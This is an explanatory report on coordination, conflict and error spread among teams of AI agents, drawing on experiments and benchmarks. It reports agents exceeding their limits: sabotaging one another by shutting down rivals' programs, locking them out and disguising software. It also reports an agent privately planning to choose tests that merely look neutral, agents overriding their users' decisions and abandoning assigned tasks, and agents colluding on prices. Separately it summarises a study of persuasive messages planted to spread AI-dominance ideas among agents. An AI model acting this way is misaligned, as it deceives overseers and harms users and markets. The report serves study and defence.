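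Conflict counts can also miss duplicated work, because two agents can do the same job without editing the same files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of changes with nearly identical titles, and about 80% of them had no file in common.

### Accidental collisions

Conflicts between agents have different causes and need different remedies. Agents with compatible tasks may accidentally interfere with each other by editing the same place, which better planning can prevent. Agents may also compete for a scarce resource, which then needs to be rationed or expanded. If their goals are incompatible, someone has to decide between the goals.

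In an early version of one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Measured per agent, 60% were involved in a name collision; measured per pair, the rate was 35% (153 of 435). Other duplications caused no technical clash. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, which they could have warned one another about.

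*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether communication prevents conflicts. Two agents each added a feature to the same software, working in separate copies. The features were compatible but overlapped in the code, so even experts' correct solutions conflicted in 77% of the 652 tasks. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The pattern held in seven of eight difficulty bands, though agents that plan early may also be more careful in other ways.

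Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but the pairs were no more likely to deliver two working features. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code depended on. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old models, succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features.

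In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew. Some decline is inevitable if a team succeeds only when every agent's feature works. The last two columns below show the success rates expected if each agent, or each pair of agents, failed independently at the rate that fits two-agent teams.

| Agents | Pairs | Observed success | If each agent fails independently | If each pair fails independently |
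|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 68.6% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

Larger teams failed more often than individual errors alone would explain, but less often than they would have if failures had risen in proportion to the number of pairs of agents.

### Few conflicts, little cooperation

In its largest experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions, which told agents either to form their own teams, to fill prescribed roles, or to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

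The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply so for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of what they proposed.

That looks like progress in coordination until one checks how much code the agents had in common. Anthropic's code-sharing score starts with the fraction of each file that other agents wrote. It then averages this fraction over all the files an agent worked on, giving more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. For an agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another, the score is

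(1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13

A score of 0 means the agent never worked on a file with anyone else. A score near 1 means it mostly made small additions to other agents' files. If n agents contribute equally to every file, each scores 1 − 1/n, the highest score equal partners can reach. Because this maximum rises with the number of agents, comparisons are safest between teams of the same size.

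The median agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. These models had few conflicts because their agents hardly worked together. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both merged most of its changes and had a relatively high sharing score, although every model's score was low. A monitor that counted only conflicts would have rated all three newer models as well coordinated.

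Working separately makes sense when a job splits easily into independent parts. In another experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared tips on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned area without communicating found 21. The group processed about four times as much text, and half of its findings were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the cost per flaw was similar. The agents in the group had little reason to conflict because none had to build on another's work.

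Separating overlapping work slows it down. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 projects under different schedules. Allowing one change at a time eliminated every overlap but lengthened the work by 167% in the median project. Delaying only changes that a model predicted would touch the same files removed 92% of overlaps and lengthened the work by 65%, so comparing the schedules by conflict count alone would favour the slower one.

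### Competition for a scarce resource

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Without a way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Repeated requests became most of the load, as in a retry storm.

The refusal rate of 99.995% is less informative than it seems because it depends on how often the agents asked. If they had asked once a second and had the same 117 jobs accepted, they would have made 80,000 requests, or about 680 for each accepted job. The acceptance rate would be about 30 times higher, but no more work would get done. For a scarce resource, it is better to count each job once, however often an agent asks, and to record how many jobs finish and how long they wait.

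### Incompatible goals

For its study of contradictory instructions, Anthropic asked three agents, all running the same model, to translate one program, each into a different programming language. Each agent had no information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each of six models.

Every model tested soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other: they shut down rival programs, blocked access to the shared machine and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

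- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop, often by apologising, removing the harmful code and asking a person to intervene.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*, reports that about 60% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force, and dozens had no settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

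A run's final outcome can hide earlier conflict. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, although a real company would have had a locked-out agent and possibly a broken service before the truce.

A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust privately expected to win and considered how to choose tests that would look neutral. The losing agents then gave up their assigned tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to their users. That criticism holds because no user agreed to the contest or its rules, even though the program could end up in only one language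 and two of the three users were bound to lose.

These runs cannot show how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic modelled the runs on behaviour it had seen in real use, but assigned the agents contradictory tasks and gave them enough access to lock each other out. According to the same commentary, these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use.

### Agreement that hides a problem

Some of Anthropic's experiments produced harmful results without visible conflict between the agents. In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without direct communication, agents matched each other's public prices to the penny. Another experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the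 others but all lose if everyone does. The agents could talk to each other, and they all adopted the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time.

Agents also agreed on wrong answers. In one test, groups of four chose between two options. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, and the facts that should have changed the decision were known only to individual agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

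More suspicion might not help, because the groups failed partly by giving too little weight to a lone dissenter. In a separate test of suspicion, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

### Measures to report alongside a conflict count

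| Companion measure | How to calculate it | What the conflict count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of sharing | The code-sharing score, or the fraction of pairs that edit a common file | Whether agents avoided clashes by working apart |
| Severity | Files and lines affected, and hours of work lost | Whether a clash is trivial or serious |
| Escalation | The most forceful action taken, even if an agent later reversed it | What happened before a peaceful ending |
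| Time to resolution | The fraction of clashes resolved within set times, such as one hour and four hours | Whether clashes persist |

Averages can mislead for the last three rows too. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, the median conflicting change affected two files, but the mean was 4.36 because a few conflicts were very large. An average time to resolution that covers only settled clashes omits the worst ones. If half of all clashes end after an hour and the rest never end, that average is one hour. Operators should also record whether each agent finished its original task or referred the decision to a person, since the contest between programming languages would score well on every measure except escalation.

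### Does conflict predict instability?

So far, the evidence supports using conflict to describe trouble among agents, but not to predict it. When given contradictory instructions, agents running all six models clashed, but Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce and agents running older models usually did not, so the presence of a clash did not indicate whether a truce would follow. In the tests by Khatua and colleagues, messages between agents reduced conflicts but not failures, so an operator who judged the teams by their conflict rate would have wrongly expected fewer failures.

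In the game-building runs, the models with many conflicts also merged few changes, which seems more encouraging. However, the two measures partly record the same event, because nobody can merge a conflicting change until someone resolves the conflict. Both also cover the whole run, so they don't show whether conflicts changed before the breakdown, as a leading indicator must.

Researchers have had more success in predicting the conflicts themselves. Subramanian and colleagues scored pairs of changes by their risk of conflict and checked how often a conflicting pair scored higher than a clean one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Checking whether the two changes edited the same file achieved 69%, and a model that also used the history of both branches achieved 90%. Operators rarely need to predict merge conflicts, because testing a pair for one takes a median of 0.02 seconds and they can test every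 pair. This makes the conflict rate easy to monitor, whether or not it is useful as a warning.

Conflict could plausibly become unstable. Suppose that resolving a clash means rewriting one of the two changes, and that the new version has the same chance c of clashing with each of the other k − 1 open changes. Each clash then leads to an average of c × (k − 1) further clashes, which is the branching ratio. If c is 5%, this ratio reaches 1 in a team of 21 agents, and a larger team would create clashes faster than it resolves them. This probably overstates the danger, because an agent can look at the other changes before rewriting its own.

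If this argument holds, it would be better to monitor how many new clashes each repair causes than the total number of clashes. Anthropic's game-building runs would be a good test because the teams ranged from 10 to 80 agents. An analyst could measure new clashes per repair in the first two hours of each run and check whether this predicts the share of changes merged in the last two hours better than the number of open pull requests does. No published analysis seems to have tried this.

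## How far do errors spread through a group of AI agents?

Agents can spread an error without any conflict between them, because one agent may accept what another wrote. When researchers plant an error and trace it, agents usually work around visible faults, such as a tool that stops responding, but a plausible false statement can reach every agent in the team. How far the statement spreads depends on its wording, where it enters and whether any agent checks it against an independent source. Most of the evidence comes from small teams, and much of it from older models.

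### How a false statement gains support

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate a yearly increase of 8.3%, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The fourth approves the report because it checks only for internal consistency. The false figure was easy to check against its source, but the fourth agent has no source to compare it with.

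Repetition also makes an error look better supported than it is. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and three agents, each right 80% of the time, confirm it. If they checked it independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in its favour. If the last two copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. The three messages may look the same in both cases, so an agent that counts confirmations cannot tell the difference.

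*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two problems in forecasting teams. In one case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

A broader study, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), simulated 15 kinds of group failure. It repeated each simulation, changing only features of the interaction, such as who could message whom or whether one agent appeared to have authority. In group decisions, the majority view won even when the moderator initially opposed it. When one agent appeared to have authority, later agents followed it and dropped plans that met the required standards.

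The study also covers sequential handoffs, where a message can change meaning as it passes down a chain, and competition for resources. In one competition, two agents helped each other to the front of a queue for cheap computing time and kept delaying the rest. This is a group failure but not a spreading error, since each agent may understand the situation perfectly. Such failures were frequent in the study, but the researchers designed each simulation to bring out a particular failure, so the results are weak evidence of how often these failures occur in ordinary deployments.

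### Planting an error and tracing it

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Researchers therefore plant a known error, a method called fault injection. They run the agents on a task without the error and again with it, then measure cascade depth by checking whether the output of each later step relies on the error.

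The clean run matters because agents also make mistakes for other reasons. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares two versions of the same multi-step task, using a small Llama model. The agent's record of earlier steps contained only correct results in one version and the agent's own results, including errors, in the other. As the record grew longer, accuracy fell from 70% to 54% with the correct record and from 70% to 17% with the agent's own. Earlier errors therefore explain about 70% of the 53-point loss, and the longer record explains the rest. Without the clean version, an analyst would have attributed the whole loss to spreading errors. The test used a single agent, but the same comparison works for a team.

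It can be hard to tell whether an agent has adopted an error or is only reporting it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that scored a team of travel-planning agents. When an agent reported a teammate's error, the judge counted the report as a new error, so a team that discussed its mistakes would have looked worse than one that ignored them. Xie and colleagues avoid this by excluding outputs that reject the planted claim.

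"Depth" can also mean different things. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) defines contamination depth as the position of the first downstream agent whose output contains the error. A low value means that the error appeared early in the chain, though it may then have reached every agent.

### A five-step pipeline

Suppose five agents work in sequence. An agent that receives correct input makes an error with probability e, and an agent that receives an error corrects it with probability c. If x is the chance that one agent's output is wrong, the chance for the next agent is

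new x = x(1 − c) + (1 − x)e

With e = 5% and c = 20%, the chance of a wrong output rises from 5% after the first agent to 8.8%, 11.6%, 13.7% and 15.3% after the next four. Amplification in the table below is the final error rate divided by the 5% error rate of one agent.

| Chance of correction per step | Wrong final results | Amplification | First-step errors that reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
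| 0% | 22.6% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 20% | 15.3% | 3.1 | 41% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 1.8 | 6% |

In longer pipelines, the error rate levels off at e ÷ (e + c), which is 20% for the middle row and 9% for the last row. Without correction, it keeps rising towards 100%.

This calculation assumes that every error is equally likely to be corrected at every step. Suppose instead that half of all errors are obvious and the next agent always corrects them, while no agent ever corrects the other half. The next agent still corrects 50% of new errors, as in the last row. But now 50% of first-step errors reach the end instead of 6%, and about 14% of final results are wrong instead of 9%. Using an average correction rate can therefore make cascades look much shorter than they are.

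Singh and Pawar's data show the same problem. They planted 346 false figures and, in one version of their agent team, compared the text at each of the three handoffs with the correct figures. These checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted figures. All three checks missed the same 23.1% of the figures, more than twice the 10.6% that Singh and Pawar predicted by multiplying the shares each check missed (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). The prediction was too low because the later checks mostly flagged figures that the first had already flagged.

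The last check flagged 10.7% of all the false figures, which Singh and Pawar interpret as a sign that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. But only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text by then, so the check flagged roughly 43% of those it could have found.

### Which errors do agents catch?

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer in 30% of runs. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting outputs from other agents or a step taken too early. Retrying did not help with these hidden faults, because each new attempt used the same bad input.

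The pattern was similar for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and Opus 4.8, a stronger one. Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs but never recovered from the other two hidden faults. When Chen and colleagues presented the same calculation as a loan application, recovery from tool failures fell to 70%, and the three hidden faults still always ruined the result.

Chen and colleagues also found that, excluding tool failures, a planted error spoiled an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage pipeline and 4.67 in a seven-stage one. They acknowledge that the task itself partly produces this growth, because each result in a chain of arithmetic depends on the one before, so an uncorrected error spoils all the rest. The failure to recover is the more useful finding, but it may overstate the problem for teams that can consult a reliable source. Most of the benefit of a repair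 method they tested came from giving it trusted earlier results.

The timing of checks also seems to affect how far errors spread. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a team checks at all. But no agent could correct the errors that the final check flagged, so that check could not improve the report. In a separate test, a similar check flagged 67% of the planted figures in the final text, so a final check might remove many errors if it could send the report back for correction.

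The checks also used the correct figures, which an operator rarely has. When GPT-4o judged the text without those figures, it flagged 72% of the errors after the first agent and 51% after the last, which supports checking early. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models.

Natural errors seem to follow a similar course. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and another 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible. By then, a message or tool result had contradicted the error in 72% of the runs, but agents acted on the contradiction in only about one in eight of these cases. In 31% of all runs, an agent or tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error.

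These percentages describe only failed runs. If an agent noticed the evidence and saved the task, that run would not be in the sample. To find out how often agents ignore contrary evidence overall, someone would have to examine successful runs in the same way.

### Chains, coordinators and peers

Xie and colleagues used six popular frameworks (software kits for building agent teams) to test how a team's structure affects the spread of errors. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, the claim reached every agent, including in some teams that had a reviewer.

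| Structure | How the planted claim spread | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent at a time, towards the end of the chain | A check at an early handoff |
| Coordinator with workers | To all workers, once the coordinator had adopted it | A coordinator that compares workers' answers with a source |
| Peers who all exchange messages | To almost every agent within three messages | Fewer links, or separate sources for each peer |

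In teams with a coordinator, the infection rate depended heavily on where the error began. When it began with the coordinator, the rate was 100% in both frameworks tested. When it began with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other. In a team of one coordinator and five workers, if an error is equally likely to start with any agent, the average rate is about 25% to 30%. That is much lower than in the peer teams, but only if the coordinator makes or adopts no more errors than a worker does. It may well make or adopt more, because it reads everybody's output.

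The 100% figures also depend on how the error entered, which was through an agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to trust. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it usually reached the final product in 12% of runs or fewer. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. The chance that an error passes from one agent to the next therefore depends on how the error is presented, not only on the team's layout. An operator who measures that chance with one type of error could be badly wrong about another.

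In any layout, errors contaminate more work when they are corrected later. In one team, errors corrected at the second step had contaminated an average of one round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds for those corrected at the sixth.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) provides some evidence that groups of language-model agents are more reliable than groups of traditional agents when some members are faulty. The result held across several group layouts.

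### What does an amplification of 17 mean?

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Their success rates, averaged over six benchmarks, do not show the very large effect of structure that these figures suggest. The last column below is calculated from those rates.

| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
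|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and peer messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The reported amplification of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if agents make errors independently and any one error ruins the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. By that limit, a ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and the teams in the main experiment had no more than four.

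Kim and colleagues define the figure as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the text the agents produced. The figure also gives little information about spread between agents, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so errors went straight into the result. Amplification on its own did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

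A coordinator does seem to reduce some kinds of error. Single agents left out information they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. When workers could also message each other directly, coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. The teams' overall success rate was no higher than a single agent's, because the gains from checking were too small or the coordination overhead was too large. The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this balance may change with stronger models.

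### How far do harmful ideas spread?

A false figure spreads only because other agents use it, but an idea can spread further if it also persuades agents to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such ideas in teams of six coding agents. They put an idea in one agent's instructions and told that agent to win over the others. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to AI dominance over humans. Another AI model had refined the wording over several rounds to help the idea spread, so the experiment shows what a determined attacker might achieve.

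Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Spread also depended on how the agents were connected. If the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the idea rarely got beyond that second agent.

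To study larger networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged chains of up to ten meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting, the agents lost their conversation and kept only their files. If an agent carrying an idea persuades each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. In tests of messages that asked agents to take a particular action, carriers that had saved the message in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so meeting two others each would be enough for it to keep spreading. Carriers that had saved it in another file passed it on in only 17% of meetings, so each would need to meet about six others.

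Ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a call for AI rights turned into a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real. A monitor that searches for the original wording could therefore report that an idea has died out while a variant is still circulating.

Self-spreading ideas are easy to stop for now, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that would overcome it. Some agents with the warning persuaded agents carrying a self-spreading message to delete it. Agents with work to do also often forgot to pass the message on. The same methods of spreading ideas mostly failed on a simulated social network, and the researchers found no idea that had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

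Newer or stronger models are not always safer. GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance but was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to messages that requested an action. The warning is unlikely to stop ordinary errors, such as a false cost figure, because they don't include a request to pass them on.

### What do multi-agent benchmarks measure?

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. In an early version of the study, with about 200 runs, these categories made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The later version had 1,600 runs, and Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that its seven frameworks failed between 41% and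 87% of the time.

To check that the categories were clear, three experts labelled 15 runs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Experts could not label every run, so Cemri and colleagues used an AI annotator for most of them. Buteau reports in *multi agent systems fail like organizations* that the annotator matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A 94% match with a kappa of 0.77 implies that the two would agree about 74% of the time by chance, probably because most failure types are absent from most runs, so the 94% alone would make the annotator look better than it is.

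Good agreement on the type of failure does not show how far an error spread, and many failures in such benchmarks involve no spread. In *MASLab* (2025), answers in the wrong format account for 22% to 57% of one system's failures, depending on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. An analyst who saw only the wrong answer might have looked for a chain of bad reasoning that did not exist.

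The models that Cemri and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, are now several generations old. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argued that better models alone would not remove every type of failure. Results with newer models partly support this. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same failure categories to more recent models and finds fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B, and that poor checking strongly predicts a failed task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, hidden errors caused Opus 4.8 to fail almost as consistently as the smaller models. The old failure rates are therefore out of date, but plausible errors are still hard to notice.

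### Do failure rates say anything about large cascades?

A deployment's failure rate, whether high or low, does not show whether it has large cascades. Suppose that two deployments each handle 100 tasks a day and fail 10% of them over a year. In the first, the failures are unrelated, so a day with more than 25 failures is very unlikely. In the second, all agents read the same memory file, and on one day in ten a false entry in that file makes every task fail. Both average 10 failures a day, but only the second regularly loses a whole day's work.

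A benchmark that starts each task with fresh agents and empty files cannot detect this difference, because errors can't carry over from one task to the next. It also limits a cascade to a single team. An error that starts in one company's team and spreads to a hundred others would appear in the results as one failed run, if at all.

Sample size also limits how well a test can rule out rare cascades. If a certain kind of cascade never appears in 1,600 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,600, or 0.19%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would see about 19 such cascades daily.

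Fault injection is more useful than a failure rate because it can estimate the branching ratio, here the number of agents that adopt an error directly from one carrier. To do so, the tests would need to leave shared files in place between tasks and use errors like those that occur in practice. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, presenting a claim as company policy raised its success rate from 12% or less in most cases to 85% or more. If each agent had five recipients and these percentages were the chances of passing the claim to each one, the branching ratio would rise from at most 0.6 to at least 4.25. A claim that the team would otherwise contain would then spread to almost every agent when presented as policy.

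## Do similar AI agents fail together?

Agents can make the same error at the same time without communicating if they share its cause, such as the underlying model, a widely copied prompt or a data feed. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to approve refunds, and all the agents run on a model that misreads dates in a certain format. When a popular shopping platform switches to that format, all 1,000 agents start refunding expired claims on the same morning, even though a map of their messages would show no links between them.

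Models from different developers may also share habits, because they learn from similar human text. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models traded on signals that had colour labels. When the experimenters swapped the colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, even though the instructions still gave the correct probabilities in full. Hansen and Lee suspect that the models had absorbed the human convention that red is bad. If so, one unusual chart could mislead agents from several developers.

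### Why adding agents stops helping

Averaging cancels most errors if they are independent, but fewer if they are correlated. Pairwise correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two agents' errors move together. It is 0 if the errors have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. The variance of the summed errors consists of N separate variances plus N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

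[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but ρσ², the variance floor, remains. Suppose agents value houses with a typical error (standard deviation) of £10,000. The average of 100 independent agents would have a typical error of £1,000. If ρ is 0.25, the average's typical error is about £5,070, and adding more agents cannot bring it below £5,000.

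The effective number of independent agents is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much. Dividing σ² by the variance above gives

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. At 0.48, they are equivalent to about two. The effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

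The formula is only useful if ρ measures the correlation between the agents' errors rather than between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models classifying software were worth 1.6 independent ones. But it compares the variation in their votes with the variation expected from independent votes, so correct agreement also counts as correlation. The same calculation would count five perfect models as one, because they would always agree.

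The average correlation can also hide a worsening problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this in groups of AI judges that voted on which of two answers was better. Suppose ten judges each err on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Three of them then develop a shared blind spot that makes them wrong on a random fifth of all questions. The correlation among those three rises to 0.56, but their correlation with the other seven falls to 0.13, because many of their errors now occur on different questions. The average correlation falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19, so the effective number of independent judges rises even though the majority vote gets worse. The vote gets worse because, on the affected questions, only three of the other seven judges need to err for the majority to be wrong.

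### Do more capable models behave more alike?

Ross and colleagues tested this with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then split each model's trades into two parts:

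trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly a model does this. The remainder is everything else that affects the trade. Ross and colleagues calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models.

Pairs of models with higher average capability had more closely correlated remainders. The researchers measured capability with users' ratings of the models and, separately, with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together accounted for 48% of the variation between pairs when using user ratings and 58% when using MMLU-Pro. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

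The variance floor was 0.010, and the remainders of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Dividing the first by the second gives an average correlation of about 0.48. On this estimate, adding more such models would not reduce the variance below that of about two independent ones.

The reported p-values of 0.001 or less overstate the evidence that correlation rises with capability, because the 21 model pairs overlap. Each model appears in six pairs, so one weak model that trades erratically would lower six correlations, and the regression would treat these as six independent pieces of evidence. Llama 3.2 3B could have had this effect, since it is far smaller than the leading models and scores lowest of the listed models on both capability measures.

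*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) handles overlapping pairs by repeatedly drawing whole models at random and recalculating the result from the pairs they form. With only seven models, that method would probably give a much wider margin of error. The choice of models is also unclear, since the paper lists capability scores for eight. One of the eight, gpt-5.4-nano, ranks third in capability by users' ratings but seventh on MMLU-Pro.

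The correlation of 0.48 is also hard to interpret. The remainder includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so two good traders with the same information would have correlated remainders too. A group of human traders answering the same scenarios would have been a useful comparison. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's random variation, so the models look more alike than they would in single trades.

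### Agreement in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues also let agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained agents that all ran the same model, alongside "noise traders" that placed random orders. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. Similarity did no harm here because the agents had accurate information and traded in the right direction.

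In another version, every agent received eight comments per round saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that considers a value of 120 to be 25% too high will aim for 96, so it sells at a price of 100 even though the price should rise. In markets with only AI agents, the tracking error was five to seven times as high as with noise traders alone. Depending on the model, 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

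Each version with misleading comments had only three runs, each with a different random seed, compared with five for the earlier markets. The effect is so large that three runs are probably enough to show its direction in this simulation. The experiment included only one asset, so it cannot show whether trouble would spread between markets.

A more serious limitation is that no market mixed different models. All agents received the same false message and an instruction to act on it, so a varied group that obeyed would have made the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows the danger of shared information rather than of similar models. Ross and colleagues make this distinction in their mathematics, where mixing models removes the correlation caused by a shared model but not that caused by a shared environment.

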